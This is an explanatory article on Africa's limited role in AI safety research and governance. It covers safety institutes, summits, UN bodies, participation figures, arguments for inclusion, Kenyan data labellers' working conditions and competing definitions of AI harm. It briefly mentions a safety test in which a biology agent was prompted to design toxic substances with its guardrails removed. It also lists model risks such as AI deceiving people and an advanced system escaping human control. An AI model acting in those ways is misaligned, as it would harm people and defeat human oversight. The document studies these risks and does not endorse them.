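# African participation in global AI safety and governance

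## AI safety, the bodies that make its rules, and Africa's place in them

Researchers, governments and communities in Africa still play a small part in studying the harms of artificial intelligence and writing rules against them. Companies in the United States and China build most of the advanced AI systems that Africans use, and government bodies in Europe, North America and Asia do most of the official testing.

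### The basic terms

AI safety is the study and prevention of harm from AI systems. People in the field disagree about how broadly to define it. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers and practitioners from Africa, uses a broad definition that covers technical, security, socioeconomic, environmental and existential risks. It distinguishes AI safety from AI security, which protects models and data against attackers, and from alignment, the technical work of making a system's behaviour match what people intend.

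They sort the risks under the headings of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large group of scientists led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, as when people spread AI-altered audio clips during Kenya's 2022 elections. Malfunction means that the system itself fails, for instance by serving African users badly because its makers trained it mostly on European and American data. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through a society, and job loss is the usual example.

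Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build. A model stops being frontier AI when newer models surpass it, which can happen within a year.

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause, or tends to cause, a given kind of harm. Evaluators test what a model can do by removing its safeguards and asking directly for something dangerous, and test how it tends to behave by leaving the safeguards on and counting how often it complies. Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, a Ghanaian company, ran the first kind of test on Moremi Bio, an AI agent for biology. Research ICT Africa reports in *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* that he prompted it to design toxic substances with no guardrails in place, and concluded that such models have significant potential for misuse, even by people with little technical training.

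AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set them up after the first AI summit in 2023, and some governments have since renamed theirs "security" institutes. Segun and colleagues found no such institutes in Africa in 2025.

### Where the rules and the evidence come from

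No single authority governs AI. The closest thing to a rulebook for frontier models is the safety policies that companies write for themselves, which set out what they will test before a release and what customers may not do with the product. The UN's scientific advisers on AI counted more than 40 types of governance instrument worldwide and found them largely voluntary and concentrated at the company level, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Companies already apply these policies in African politics. After Ghana's last presidential election, OpenAI disclosed that it had found and banned, under its own rules, the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that was using ChatGPT to write comments for its social media posts. Segun and colleagues describe this activity as an attempt to influence the result.

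Governments pool their AI testing expertise in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026). The network works on the science of testing and has no regulatory power. A typical product is its list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which NIST, the American standards agency, announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025, a change that the UK government attributed to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in *Efforts to share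 best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The AI summits are larger and more political. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The summits produce declarations, which governments may choose whether to sign. The 2026 New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). The summits are unlikely to produce anything stronger soon because, according to *Global AI governance at a crossroads* in Arab News, the United States accepts voluntary coordination but refuses binding global governance.

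All 54 African states have a seat at the United Nations by right. The General Assembly has created two bodies for AI: a Scientific Panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue among governments, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Chatham House notes that the Geneva process cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to achieve most on technical matters such as common terminology and incident reporting. China has promoted a separate venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, ten of them African, agreed to found in July 2026 (*29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026).

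Standards bodies work in much more detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the engineers' association IEEE publish technical documents that define terms and prescribe how to measure or manage a system. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) counts 117 AI standards from these organisations by mid-2024, up from three in 2018. The report's publisher, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, is a group of experts that the UN assembled in 2023. It also observed that the organisations share no agreed definition of fairness, transparency or safety. The wording of a standard can therefore settle a good deal of policy, even when it looks like a drafting question.

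Finally, some jurisdictions are so large that their laws matter abroad. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the European market, wherever they have their offices, so a Nairobi firm with customers in Germany has to follow rules that no Kenyan voted on. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls this "regulatory spillover" and counts it among four asymmetries that drive developing countries apart. Chatham House views the Act more favorably, as a ready-made standard that other countries could adopt.

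### Three degrees of participation

"Participation" can mean very different things in these venues, and it helps to keep three degrees of it apart.

The weakest form of participation is consultation, in which the drafters of a rule ask for an opinion but remain free to ignore it. Consultation can still put a problem on the agenda that the drafters had not thought of, but the person consulted has no remedy if nothing comes of it.

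Holding a seat or a vote is a stronger form of participation. A government with a seat can propose wording, object to it and trade its support for something it wants. How much influence this gives depends on the venue. African states hold 54 of the 193 seats in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly cannot compel an AI company to do anything. Only one of the international network's ten members is African, but the others include the governments with the most experience of testing frontier models.

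The third degree is producing the evidence on which others decide. A government that has a vote but no evidence of its own has to rely on other people's findings. Before a summit or a regulator can act on a risk, somebody has to choose which harm to look for, in which languages and among which users, and pay for the work. The Advisory Body wrote that gaps in representation may affect how scientific assessments are "scoped, resourced and conducted".

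Countries do not move through these degrees in a fixed order. Akogo did not need a seat on any rule-making body to run his test on Moremi Bio. A delegation can also attend every meeting for years without presenting any measurements from its own country. Even when a country has evidence, it may not gain influence, because the people with votes may decline to read it.

### The starting position in figures

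The most familiar statistic on the subject comes from the Advisory Body, which examined formal membership in seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven rich countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all of them. Another 118 countries, 48 of them African, were party to none.

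| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 0 | 29 |
| Eastern European | 1 | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| African | 48 | 54 |

The choice of initiatives makes African participation look somewhat lower than it otherwise might. The sample leaves out the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but includes products of the G7 and the G20, which a country cannot simply apply to join. The Advisory Body also did not count a state as involved merely because it belongs to the African Union, so the measure excludes anything the Union does on its members' behalf. The measure mostly records endorsement, so a country that signed a finished declaration scores the same as one that wrote half of it. The figure may therefore still overstate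 the role of some of the six African states that do appear.

The 2024 count is also old. The Advisory Body expected its analysis to be out of date within months, and since then there have been two more summits, as well as the Geneva dialogue and the agreement on the Chinese-sponsored organisation. If that organisation were added to the list, its ten African founders alone would change the result. The ITU, in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), still put the number of countries with no meaningful voice in AI governance at over 100, while crediting the African Union with an active role at the Paris summit. That measure is looser than the 2024 count, so the two cannot be compared to show a trend.

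Figures on AI use are more recent but in some ways less reliable. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, with 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft gives no total for Africa. Its country estimates, which the South African news site TechCentral extracted, are 23.1% for South Africa, about 15% for Namibia and Botswana, 14.8% for Egypt, 10.1% for Nigeria, 8.7% for Kenya, and below 8% for Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia. By the second quarter the world figure had risen to 18.8% and the gap had widened again, with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

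Microsoft estimates these numbers from activity on its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Where it has too little data, it uses the regional average. It did this for many sub-Saharan countries in the late 2025 figures, according to a note to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), so small differences in rank among them mean little.

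Estimates of AI use in Kenya vary widely with the method used. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, compares Microsoft's figure of 8.7% with a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month. The survey excludes people who are offline, which explains part of the gap, but not all of it. If it were the only cause, only about one Kenyan in eleven would be online, and far more are. Online surveys probably attract keen users, and Microsoft's data probably miss some use on phones. The true share lies somewhere between the two figures, but nobody has determined it precisely.

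*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund, identifies unreliable electricity, thin digital infrastructure, scarce technical skills and weak regulation as the main obstacles to AI use in sub-Saharan Africa. It estimates that AI could raise productivity by between 0.2% and 2.1% over ten years, depending on policy and on how large AI's economic effect proves to be. Its central concern is that the region will adopt AI too slowly, though it also lists growing dependence on foreign providers among the risks. A finance minister who followed its advice would start with power lines and data cables, and might reasonably ask how much to spend on safety testing.

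### Fifty-four states

Africa's 54 states have different interests, and "African perspectives" on AI cover a range of positions. Microsoft estimates that South Africans use generative AI at about three times the rate of Ugandans. Ten of the 54 governments signed up to the Chinese-sponsored organisation. Segun and colleagues argue for a common African agenda, but they acknowledge that the continent is highly diverse in language, culture, economy and environment, and that its AI policies differ accordingly. They think African countries do share a history of outside powers overriding their sovereignty, and that this gives them good reason to want control over their own technology.

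Researchers who agree that Africa needs a larger role can still have different concerns. Presenting his work at a webinar in September 2025, Akogo warned that somebody could already be using AI to design toxic agents that no country is prepared for. At the same event, Scott Timcke of the think tank Research ICT Africa agreed that the danger was serious but emphasized justice, saying that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some."

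Governments and their citizens may disagree about AI. Ugandan police say facial recognition cameras helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, while Ugandan activists see the cameras as a threat because of the government's human rights record. Both views are African, but a Ugandan delegate at an international meeting would most likely present only the police view. The African Union is responsible for coordinating its member states' positions, but its 2024 Continental AI Strategy is non-binding guidance.

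## The arguments for African participation and the objections to them

Advocates of a larger African role in AI safety make six main arguments for two different demands. The first demand is for better data about how AI systems behave in Africa, which a government office in London could meet by paying for a survey in Lagos. The second is for a share in the decisions. An opponent can accept the first demand and reject the second, so it matters which demand each argument supports.

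### Knowledge

Segun and colleagues argue that rules written without African evidence will miss some AI failures. AI systems can fail in African settings in ways that their makers do not see at home, and rule-makers can guard only against failures they know about. One of their examples is credit scoring. Much of Africa's economy is informal, so a scoring model that leaves out informal trade may shut out people who would have repaid their loans.

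The evidence that safety tests often do not transfer between settings supports the first statement, and few people would dispute the second. But the conclusion is modest, because a foreign laboratory could hire Yoruba speakers, test its model with them and fix what they found without involving any African government. Local researchers would probably ask better questions than visitors, which is a reason to employ them, but the laboratory could do that without giving anyone a vote.

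The argument also assumes that ignorance causes the failures, but Facebook's handling of hate speech around the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region casts doubt on that. Nearly a year before the fighting started, the UN's expert on freedom of expression urged social media companies to set up fast channels for Ethiopian civil society to report dangerous posts. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, because removals would have hurt its user engagement metrics. Ethiopians whom the company had recruited to flag such posts found it complacent, and one recalled staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba is a critic of Meta, Facebook's owner, and the courts have yet to decide the case. If this account is right, though, the company had local knowledge but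 lacked a reason to act on it, so more data would not have helped much.

### Exposure

Those who bear a serious risk should have a say in the decisions that create it. Africans will bear much of the risk from advanced AI. They should therefore have a say in how companies and governments develop it. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) defend the second premise at length. They expected AI to be able to match or beat people at a wide range of economically valuable work within five to ten years, and they ask what such AI would do in countries with weak institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies built on cheap labour.

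They describe six dangers. Firms in rich countries may automate work they now send abroad, which would deprive poorer countries of their main advantage in trade. Wars may become deadlier. Governments may use AI to watch and censor citizens who can rarely count on the courts for help. AI systems may manipulate people, especially where trust in technology is high and people have had little schooling (66% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa could read in 2020, against 89% worldwide). Models that carry Western norms may crowd out other cultures. An AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend could kill very large numbers of people anywhere. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, also expect the harm to be disproportionately severe in Africa, partly because security threats do the most damage where people are least prepared.

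Abungu and colleagues argue that domestic law would offer limited protection, because people can get round a national ban on an online model with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run the model may be in another country. They conclude that governments in the Global South have to influence these systems while companies are still building them.

Some of their evidence is thin. They rely partly on a survey of Brazil, India, South Africa and China to show that people in the Global South trust AI readily. Only one of these countries is African, and they exclude China from their own definition of the Global South.

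The first premise also needs support. Airline passengers bear the risk of a crash without voting on the aircraft's design, and hardly anyone thinks this unjust, because regulators who answer to the public check the design. Kenyans who use an American model have no such regulator at any stage of its development, so their claim to protection becomes a claim to a say. If someone accountable to Kenyans did check the models, exposure alone would no longer justify a say.

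### Legitimacy

Before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, Sumaya Nur Adan made a more practical argument to the governments of rich countries in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*. She reasons that AI capabilities spread as they become cheaper, so safety rules will eventually have to hold in many countries, and that governments commit more firmly to rules they helped write. She concludes that rich countries should bring the others in early. Her example is software for designing biological molecules, which needs fairly little computing power. If one country failed to stop the publication of a tool that helps people build biological weapons, every other country would be at risk. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led advocacy group, adds that wide participation leaves companies fewer lightly regulated places to move to.

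This argument supports only a seat for African governments in drafting the rules. Giving the drafters better data about African citizens would not make those governments feel bound by the rules.

The historical evidence that international agreements fail when they exclude countries is mixed. Adan cites two failures, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, and suggests that they failed because rich countries had shut others out. But opposition within rich countries was also a major cause of both failures. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Adan also concedes that countries often adopt rules they had no part in writing. Many copied the European Union's data protection law, and more than 130 joined a plan for a global minimum tax that began among OECD and G20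 members.

Those countries stood to gain from complying, through easier trade with Europe or extra tax revenue, for example. The legitimacy argument is more convincing for rules that only burden a government, like a ban on releasing a useful but dangerous tool.

Adan also warned that excluded countries might turn to rival coalitions and named China as a likely organiser. Ten African states have since agreed to help found China's AI organisation, though they might have done so anyway.

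### Lock-in

Iluobe and Selvan (2026) argue in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* that today's AI rules and institutions will shape the technology for decades, and that countries that engage early will have more influence than those that don't. It follows that African governments should engage now. Adan argues that if the wording of the first agreements concentrates on stopping the spread of dangerous technology, countries that want the technology for development may find the agreements hard to accept later.

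This argument is a reason to act quickly on whatever the other arguments support, but by itself it does not show that anyone deserves to participate. Its strength also depends on what governments are choosing. Summit declarations are not binding, and the international network has already changed its name once, so a country that joins late may not have lost much. Infrastructure choices are harder to reverse, because a ministry that keeps its records with one cloud company has to pay to move them, and a data centre stays where its owner built it.

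### Sovereignty

Segun and colleagues begin with African countries' shared history of outside interference. They add that dependence on American and Chinese AI companies gives outsiders new leverage over these countries. They conclude that African countries should control their own technology and take their own position in international talks.

As evidence of this dependence, Segun and colleagues cite Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, Alibaba's cloud services in South Africa, and a $1 billion package for Kenya that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced in 2024. They also mention a 2020 report alleging that China eavesdropped on the African Union's headquarters through Huawei cameras. The Chinese government denied the allegation.

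African governments have sometimes added to the problem. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) identifies at least 12 publicly documented dealings between the Kenyan state and technology companies since 2023, in areas from agriculture to public infrastructure, but Kenyans cannot see the agreements behind many of them.

Sovereignty can also mean a government's freedom to control its own citizens. In 2022 Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's internal systems so that it could delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile. Wiaterek and colleagues say that sovereignty should advance the well-being of society and not "authoritarian tendencies". They want African expertise in assessing risks, so that African governments can enter international talks with knowledge of their own.

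A limited form of technological independence is easier to defend than full independence, and more realistic, since Africa has far too little computing power to build its own frontier models. It leads first to training and hiring experts at home. It is less closely linked to international rules, because a government that cares most about control may prefer not to be bound by any.

### Contribution

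The sixth argument is that people whose labour makes a product possible should have a say in the rules for it. Many African workers do the manual work behind AI. Data labellers attach descriptions to images, text and video so that a model can learn from them, and content moderators review the posts that users report. These workers have no say in the rules for AI, so rule-makers should give them one.

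The best-documented industry is in Kenya. The country's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers, according to Segun and colleagues, though that figure presumably covers much more than AI. Koebler (2026) found in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that labellers in Nairobi often earn just a few dollars a day. One labeller, Michael Geoffrey Asia, annotated pornography for eight hours a day and then worked a second job posing as an AI companion in sexual chats. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

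Much of the controversy concerns Sama, a San Francisco company with a large Nairobi office that worked for both Meta and OpenAI. Sama started labelling data for Meta in 2017, and by 2019 its Nairobi office was moderating Meta's content for all of Africa, according to the Kenyan technology site Tech-ish. After lawsuits and complaints about working conditions, it gave up moderation in 2023 and concentrated on labelling. Meta ended a major contract in April 2026, and Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November the company was liquidating its assets and blaming the lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

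Sama gives a different account of the jobs. TechTrends' *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026) reports that the company's Kenyan head told reporters that staff had living wages, medical cover and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners. Sama had also said that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. Vota's *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (2026) questions this claim and points out that Sama also said it wanted workers to move on within two years.

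Workers have mostly pursued their complaints through the courts. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Another 184 former moderators are still waiting for a ruling, which the court postponed again in February 2026. The claimants seek more than $1.6 billion, according to the news site HapaKenya (2026). A further 30 former moderators want 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, also called for investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

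These facts are a strong argument for better labour law but a weaker one for a role in AI safety. A worker who makes brake pads can demand fair pay and a safe factory, but has no special claim to write traffic law. The non-disclosure agreements matter more for safety, because they prevent moderators and labellers from reporting harmful material and bad outputs that outsiders have not seen. Lifting the agreements would give rule-makers better data, whether or not the workers had a role in making the rules.

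The workers' bargaining power is also shrinking. Kenya's AI outsourcing depends on a handful of large American clients, according to ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts*, and Segun and colleagues expect automation to eliminate much of the outsourced work. If companies stopped needing African labour, an argument for participation that relied on it would weaken.

### Power over the developers

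Sceptics reply that only a few governments can make a frontier developer change a model before its release. They argue that if the United States and China agreed on safe practices, most of the danger would be gone, whatever happened in Africa. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) addresses this objection as it applies to catastrophic risks. In her own article, Adan grants that the objection has merit for now but argues that it will weaken as AI capabilities spread.

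The sceptics' reasoning would also exclude countries such as Australia and Singapore, which nobody proposes to exclude. Neither hosts any of the leading developers, yet both belong to the international network.

African states have some power over companies that operate on their territory. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal refused to stop content moderators' cases against Meta, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws. Kenya's High Court has accepted a separate petition over the Tigray war. One of the petitioners is Abrham Meareg, whose father was shot dead in 2021 after Facebook posts singled him out as a Tigrayan. Meta argued that Kenyan law did not apply to a company registered elsewhere. The court disagreed, according to Gathimba, because moderators were reviewing Facebook content in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their case.

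Regulators have begun to act as well. In 2024 Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI. In March 2026 Kenya's data protection office confirmed that it was looking into possible privacy violations involving Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, according to HapaKenya.

This power has limits. The Nairobi moderation work that gave the High Court its jurisdiction ended in 2023, and a company with no local operations would be harder to sue. Damages also come after the harm and give a court no control over how a company trains its next model. To influence that training, African governments would need to act together or persuade the governments that do have control. Abungu and colleagues recommend coalitions for this purpose.

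### Electricity and health first

The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu said in 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while the continent lacks ordinary electricity. Iluobe and Selvan discuss his remark alongside the more general view that AI safety is a luxury good. On this view, a government short of clinics and power stations should spend its limited staff and money on those first, and worry about uncertain risks when it is richer.

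Iluobe and Selvan give two answers. The first is that the most important AI risks for African countries have already arrived. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are happening now, and dependence on foreign technology is growing, so countries cannot leave safety until later. An opinion piece in Rwanda's The New Times similarly argues that AI tools already influence decisions in schools, hospitals and banks across the Global South. But harms that are already happening can still be small, and Iluobe and Selvan do not make the comparison needed to show that AI safety deserves money that would otherwise go to a clinic.

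Iluobe and Selvan's second answer is that the trade-off between safety and opportunity is not fixed. Large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize, and optimistic talk about AI hides the constraints. They think that governments neglect safety partly for these reasons and not only because of poverty. That may well explain the neglect, but it does not show that the neglect is a mistake, since a government can reach the right priorities even when a company with a commercial interest influences it.

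A better reply is that African governments have already rejected Elumelu's objection to spending time on AI at all, by writing AI strategies and courting investors. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". A government that buys AI systems for its hospitals cannot use the shortage of electricity as a reason to skip checking them.

Sending an expert to an international meeting costs very little compared with building a power station, and Wiaterek and colleagues suggest that countries share experts through a regional body. The objection that AI safety is a luxury good is much stronger against setting up an expensive testing institute in every country.

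### Slower and weaker agreements

Including more countries in a negotiation usually means more interests to satisfy, and Adan accepts that this can delay or wreck an agreement. An agreement that every country can sign may also require very little of them. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports broad agreement that leaving out most of the world's perspectives would create the conditions for AI to entrench global inequality.

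The value of reaching a deal quickly depends on how fast dangerous capabilities spread. If only a handful of companies will have them for several years, a quick, strict deal among a few governments could do more good than a slow one among 193. If cheap copies appear within months, the same deal would soon stop working in most of the world.

Negotiators can also use both kinds of meeting, as Adan recommends, and keep some discussions small. Even a small group can include African members. A group of ten governments would probably take no longer to reach agreement if it had three African members instead of one, though deciding which three to include is a harder problem.

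### Who speaks for Africa

The written case for African participation comes from a small group of writers. Cecil Abungu worked on the 2023 paper about bystanders, the 2024 paper about highly capable AI, the 2025 brief with Wiaterek and Okolo, and the white paper by Segun and colleagues. Adan worked on two of these four and also wrote her own article. Several of the writers held positions at Cambridge, Oxford or Harvard. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of African opinion than the number of publications suggests, though this does not make them wrong.

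Governments have a better formal claim, since they can sign agreements on behalf of a country. But their interests can differ greatly from those of the people in the arguments above, as they do in Kenya. Atieno and colleagues report that when moderators sued Meta's contractor, the contractor took its problem to the president. Gathimba thinks that the government, which wants outsourcing jobs, has in effect sided with Meta. A Kenyan official at a safety meeting might therefore oppose rules that Kenyan moderators want, and would have reason to, because thousands of other Kenyans need the work.

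One African country also does not represent the others. In May 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues wrote of Africa's "exclusion" from the international network of safety institutes, although Kenya had taken part in the network's launch six months earlier. Either they overlooked Kenya or they did not think one government's envoy could represent a continent.

Defenders of participation can fairly answer that nobody expects delegates from other regions to speak for everyone there. Britain keeps its seat even though its delegate does not speak for every Briton, let alone for Europe. An imperfect African delegate also seems better than none, as long as others can contradict the delegate in public. Coordination through the African Union would help with the differences between countries, but it would do less for the moderators, because the Union's members are the same governments.

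## The dispute over which harms count as AI safety

African writers who want a larger role in AI safety disagree about what the field should study. Some would start with the ordinary systems that already decide who gets a loan or a pension. Others worry most about rare disasters that frontier AI could cause, and a third group thinks the field's basic ideas about harm need revising. The definition of AI safety matters because governments have set up AI safety testing teams, some of which can examine models before release, and these teams pay less attention to harms outside the definition.

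### Harm after release

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) divides AI risks by source into model risks and deployment risks. Model risks come from what a model can do, such as deceive people, act on its own, break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an organisation uses a system among particular people, and include discrimination, exclusion, surveillance, language failures and decisions that nobody can challenge. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, considers model risks legitimate and serious. But she thinks international efforts concentrate on them and leave deployment risks largely unmeasured.

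She gives four examples of deployment risk: a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system with no route of appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. She calls such harms "slow violence", a phrase the literary scholar Rob Nixon made popular for damage that builds up gradually and out of sight. In her view, these harms can be existential for people who have no other lender, clinic or source of income, even though they look minor from a distance.

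Orembo also doubts that rules designed in rich countries would help. Many of these rules rely on disclosure, requiring a company to publish its test results or rate its system by risk. But a published report protects people only if a journalist notices the problem, a regulator orders a change, or a court awards damages. Orembo lists what this requires: working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and internet, formal employment that leaves records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Without these, a company can comply with the disclosure rules without changing what it does.

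Her point applies more in some African countries than in others. Disclosure would be more useful in Kenya, where courts have let cases against Meta proceed, though slowly, than in a country whose judges would not hear them.

### What passing an evaluation shows

Orembo writes that a model can "pass every frontier safety evaluation" and still produce unsafe outcomes when someone deploys it elsewhere. This is true, but the reasons and remedies differ among her four examples.

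The tests miss some errors in medical translation. Orembo reports that the UN Scientific Panel described machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides". An evaluation of whether a model can help build a weapon would not reveal that mistake. But the fault is in the model before anyone deploys it, so a tester who spoke the language could find it. This supports more model testing, in more languages.

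No test of a model could reveal that a welfare office has no appeals procedure. Even a system that decided 99% of cases correctly would wrong 10,000 people in a million, and whether they could get their money back would depend on law and staffing. A government can also make a digital identity compulsory without using AI. For credit scoring, lenders generally use small statistical models that frontier evaluations were never meant to cover, so an audit of which applicants a lender turns down would be more useful.

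Orembo's claim therefore shows that passing a frontier evaluation does not prove a system is safe, but it does not show that these evaluations are bad at detecting the dangers they test for. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, similarly concludes that nobody can assure a system's safety without considering its intended use. A school and a hospital, for example, can accept different harms.

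*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from contextual evaluations, which examine how a model changes what its users do and decide. A contextual evaluation of a translation tool might follow nurses as they use it and check what medication their patients take.

### The case for severe risks

Researchers at the ILINA Program, which began as the Initiative for Longtermism in Africa, think Africans pay too little attention to the worst harms frontier AI could cause. Abungu and colleagues argue that general concern about AI "will not suffice" and want governments in the Global South to appoint expert groups that study highly capable AI specifically. A general AI committee would probably fill its agenda with problems people already complain about.

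There is some evidence of neglect. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, found in *Risky Business* that 27% of 141 Global South countries had national AI strategies, none of which addressed biological weapons. Grace Chege, an ILINA researcher, writes in Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* that AI funding in Africa goes mainly to health, farming and education, and that the region shows little interest in safety research. She advises researchers to apply for this development funding, for instance by showing the funders of an education project how misinformation could harm its students. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, an online post, argues that such development projects are valuable but separate from safety.

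Ireri and colleagues reserve the term "severe AI risk" for harm that is very large, arrives suddenly and would not have happened without frontier AI. If an AI system caused 1,000 deaths over a decade, they would probably call that a societal impact. They keep the category narrow to concentrate resources where the risk is greatest, and they note that slow harms need different methods of study. They also assume that a society can manage and recover from gradual harm more easily than from a sudden shock.

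Orembo's account of weak institutions casts doubt on that last assumption. A society manages a slow harm by noticing it and correcting the cause, which takes records, regulators and courts. If a lender's scoring model leads it to reject informal traders for ten years, no single event prompts a response, and the traders may not learn that software was responsible. But countries with weak institutions also cope badly with sudden disasters, and deaths cannot be reversed the way a loan refusal can. It is also hard to say how much of the exclusion is due to AI, since banks turned away informal traders long before they had scoring models. Since weak institutions make both slow and sudden harms worse, their existence does not show which kind additional researchers should study.

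Iluobe and Selvan divide AI safety into two complementary categories. "Proximate safety" covers near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, election manipulation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. "Structural safety" covers longer-term dangers: AI-enabled power concentrated in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals contrary to human welfare. They say that neither category matters more. Failures in one can also contribute to failures in the other, as when disinformation weakens the democratic institutions that might otherwise restrain a powerful company.

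The distinction is most useful for deciding who should act. A government can handle much of proximate safety with domestic regulation and some cooperation from companies, but structural safety requires international agreements. Iluobe and Selvan also use the distinction to explain why African governments discuss structural risks so little. Proximate harms have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, and politicians see deepfakes of themselves, whereas a worry about concentrated power is much harder to turn into a bill.

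These classifications overlap less than one might expect. The table applies each set of definitions to the same five harms.

| Harm | Orembo | Iluobe and Selvan | Ireri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scoring model refuses loans to informal traders | Deployment risk | Proximate | Not severe, because gradual |
| Deepfakes mislead voters | No clear place | Proximate | Severe only if mass harm quickly follows |
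| A chatbot helps someone build a biological weapon | Model risk | No clear place | Severe if the toll is high enough |
| A country comes to depend on foreign AI companies | No clear place | Structural | Not severe, because gradual |
| An advanced system escapes human control | Model risk | Structural | Severe if the toll is high enough |

Two writers who both complain about "neglected risks" may therefore mean different things. Iluobe and Selvan worry a great deal about foreign dependence, which Ireri and colleagues would not count as a severe risk. Biological weapons have no obvious place in Iluobe and Selvan's scheme, though frontier developers often put them near the top of their lists of risks.

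### The decolonial critique

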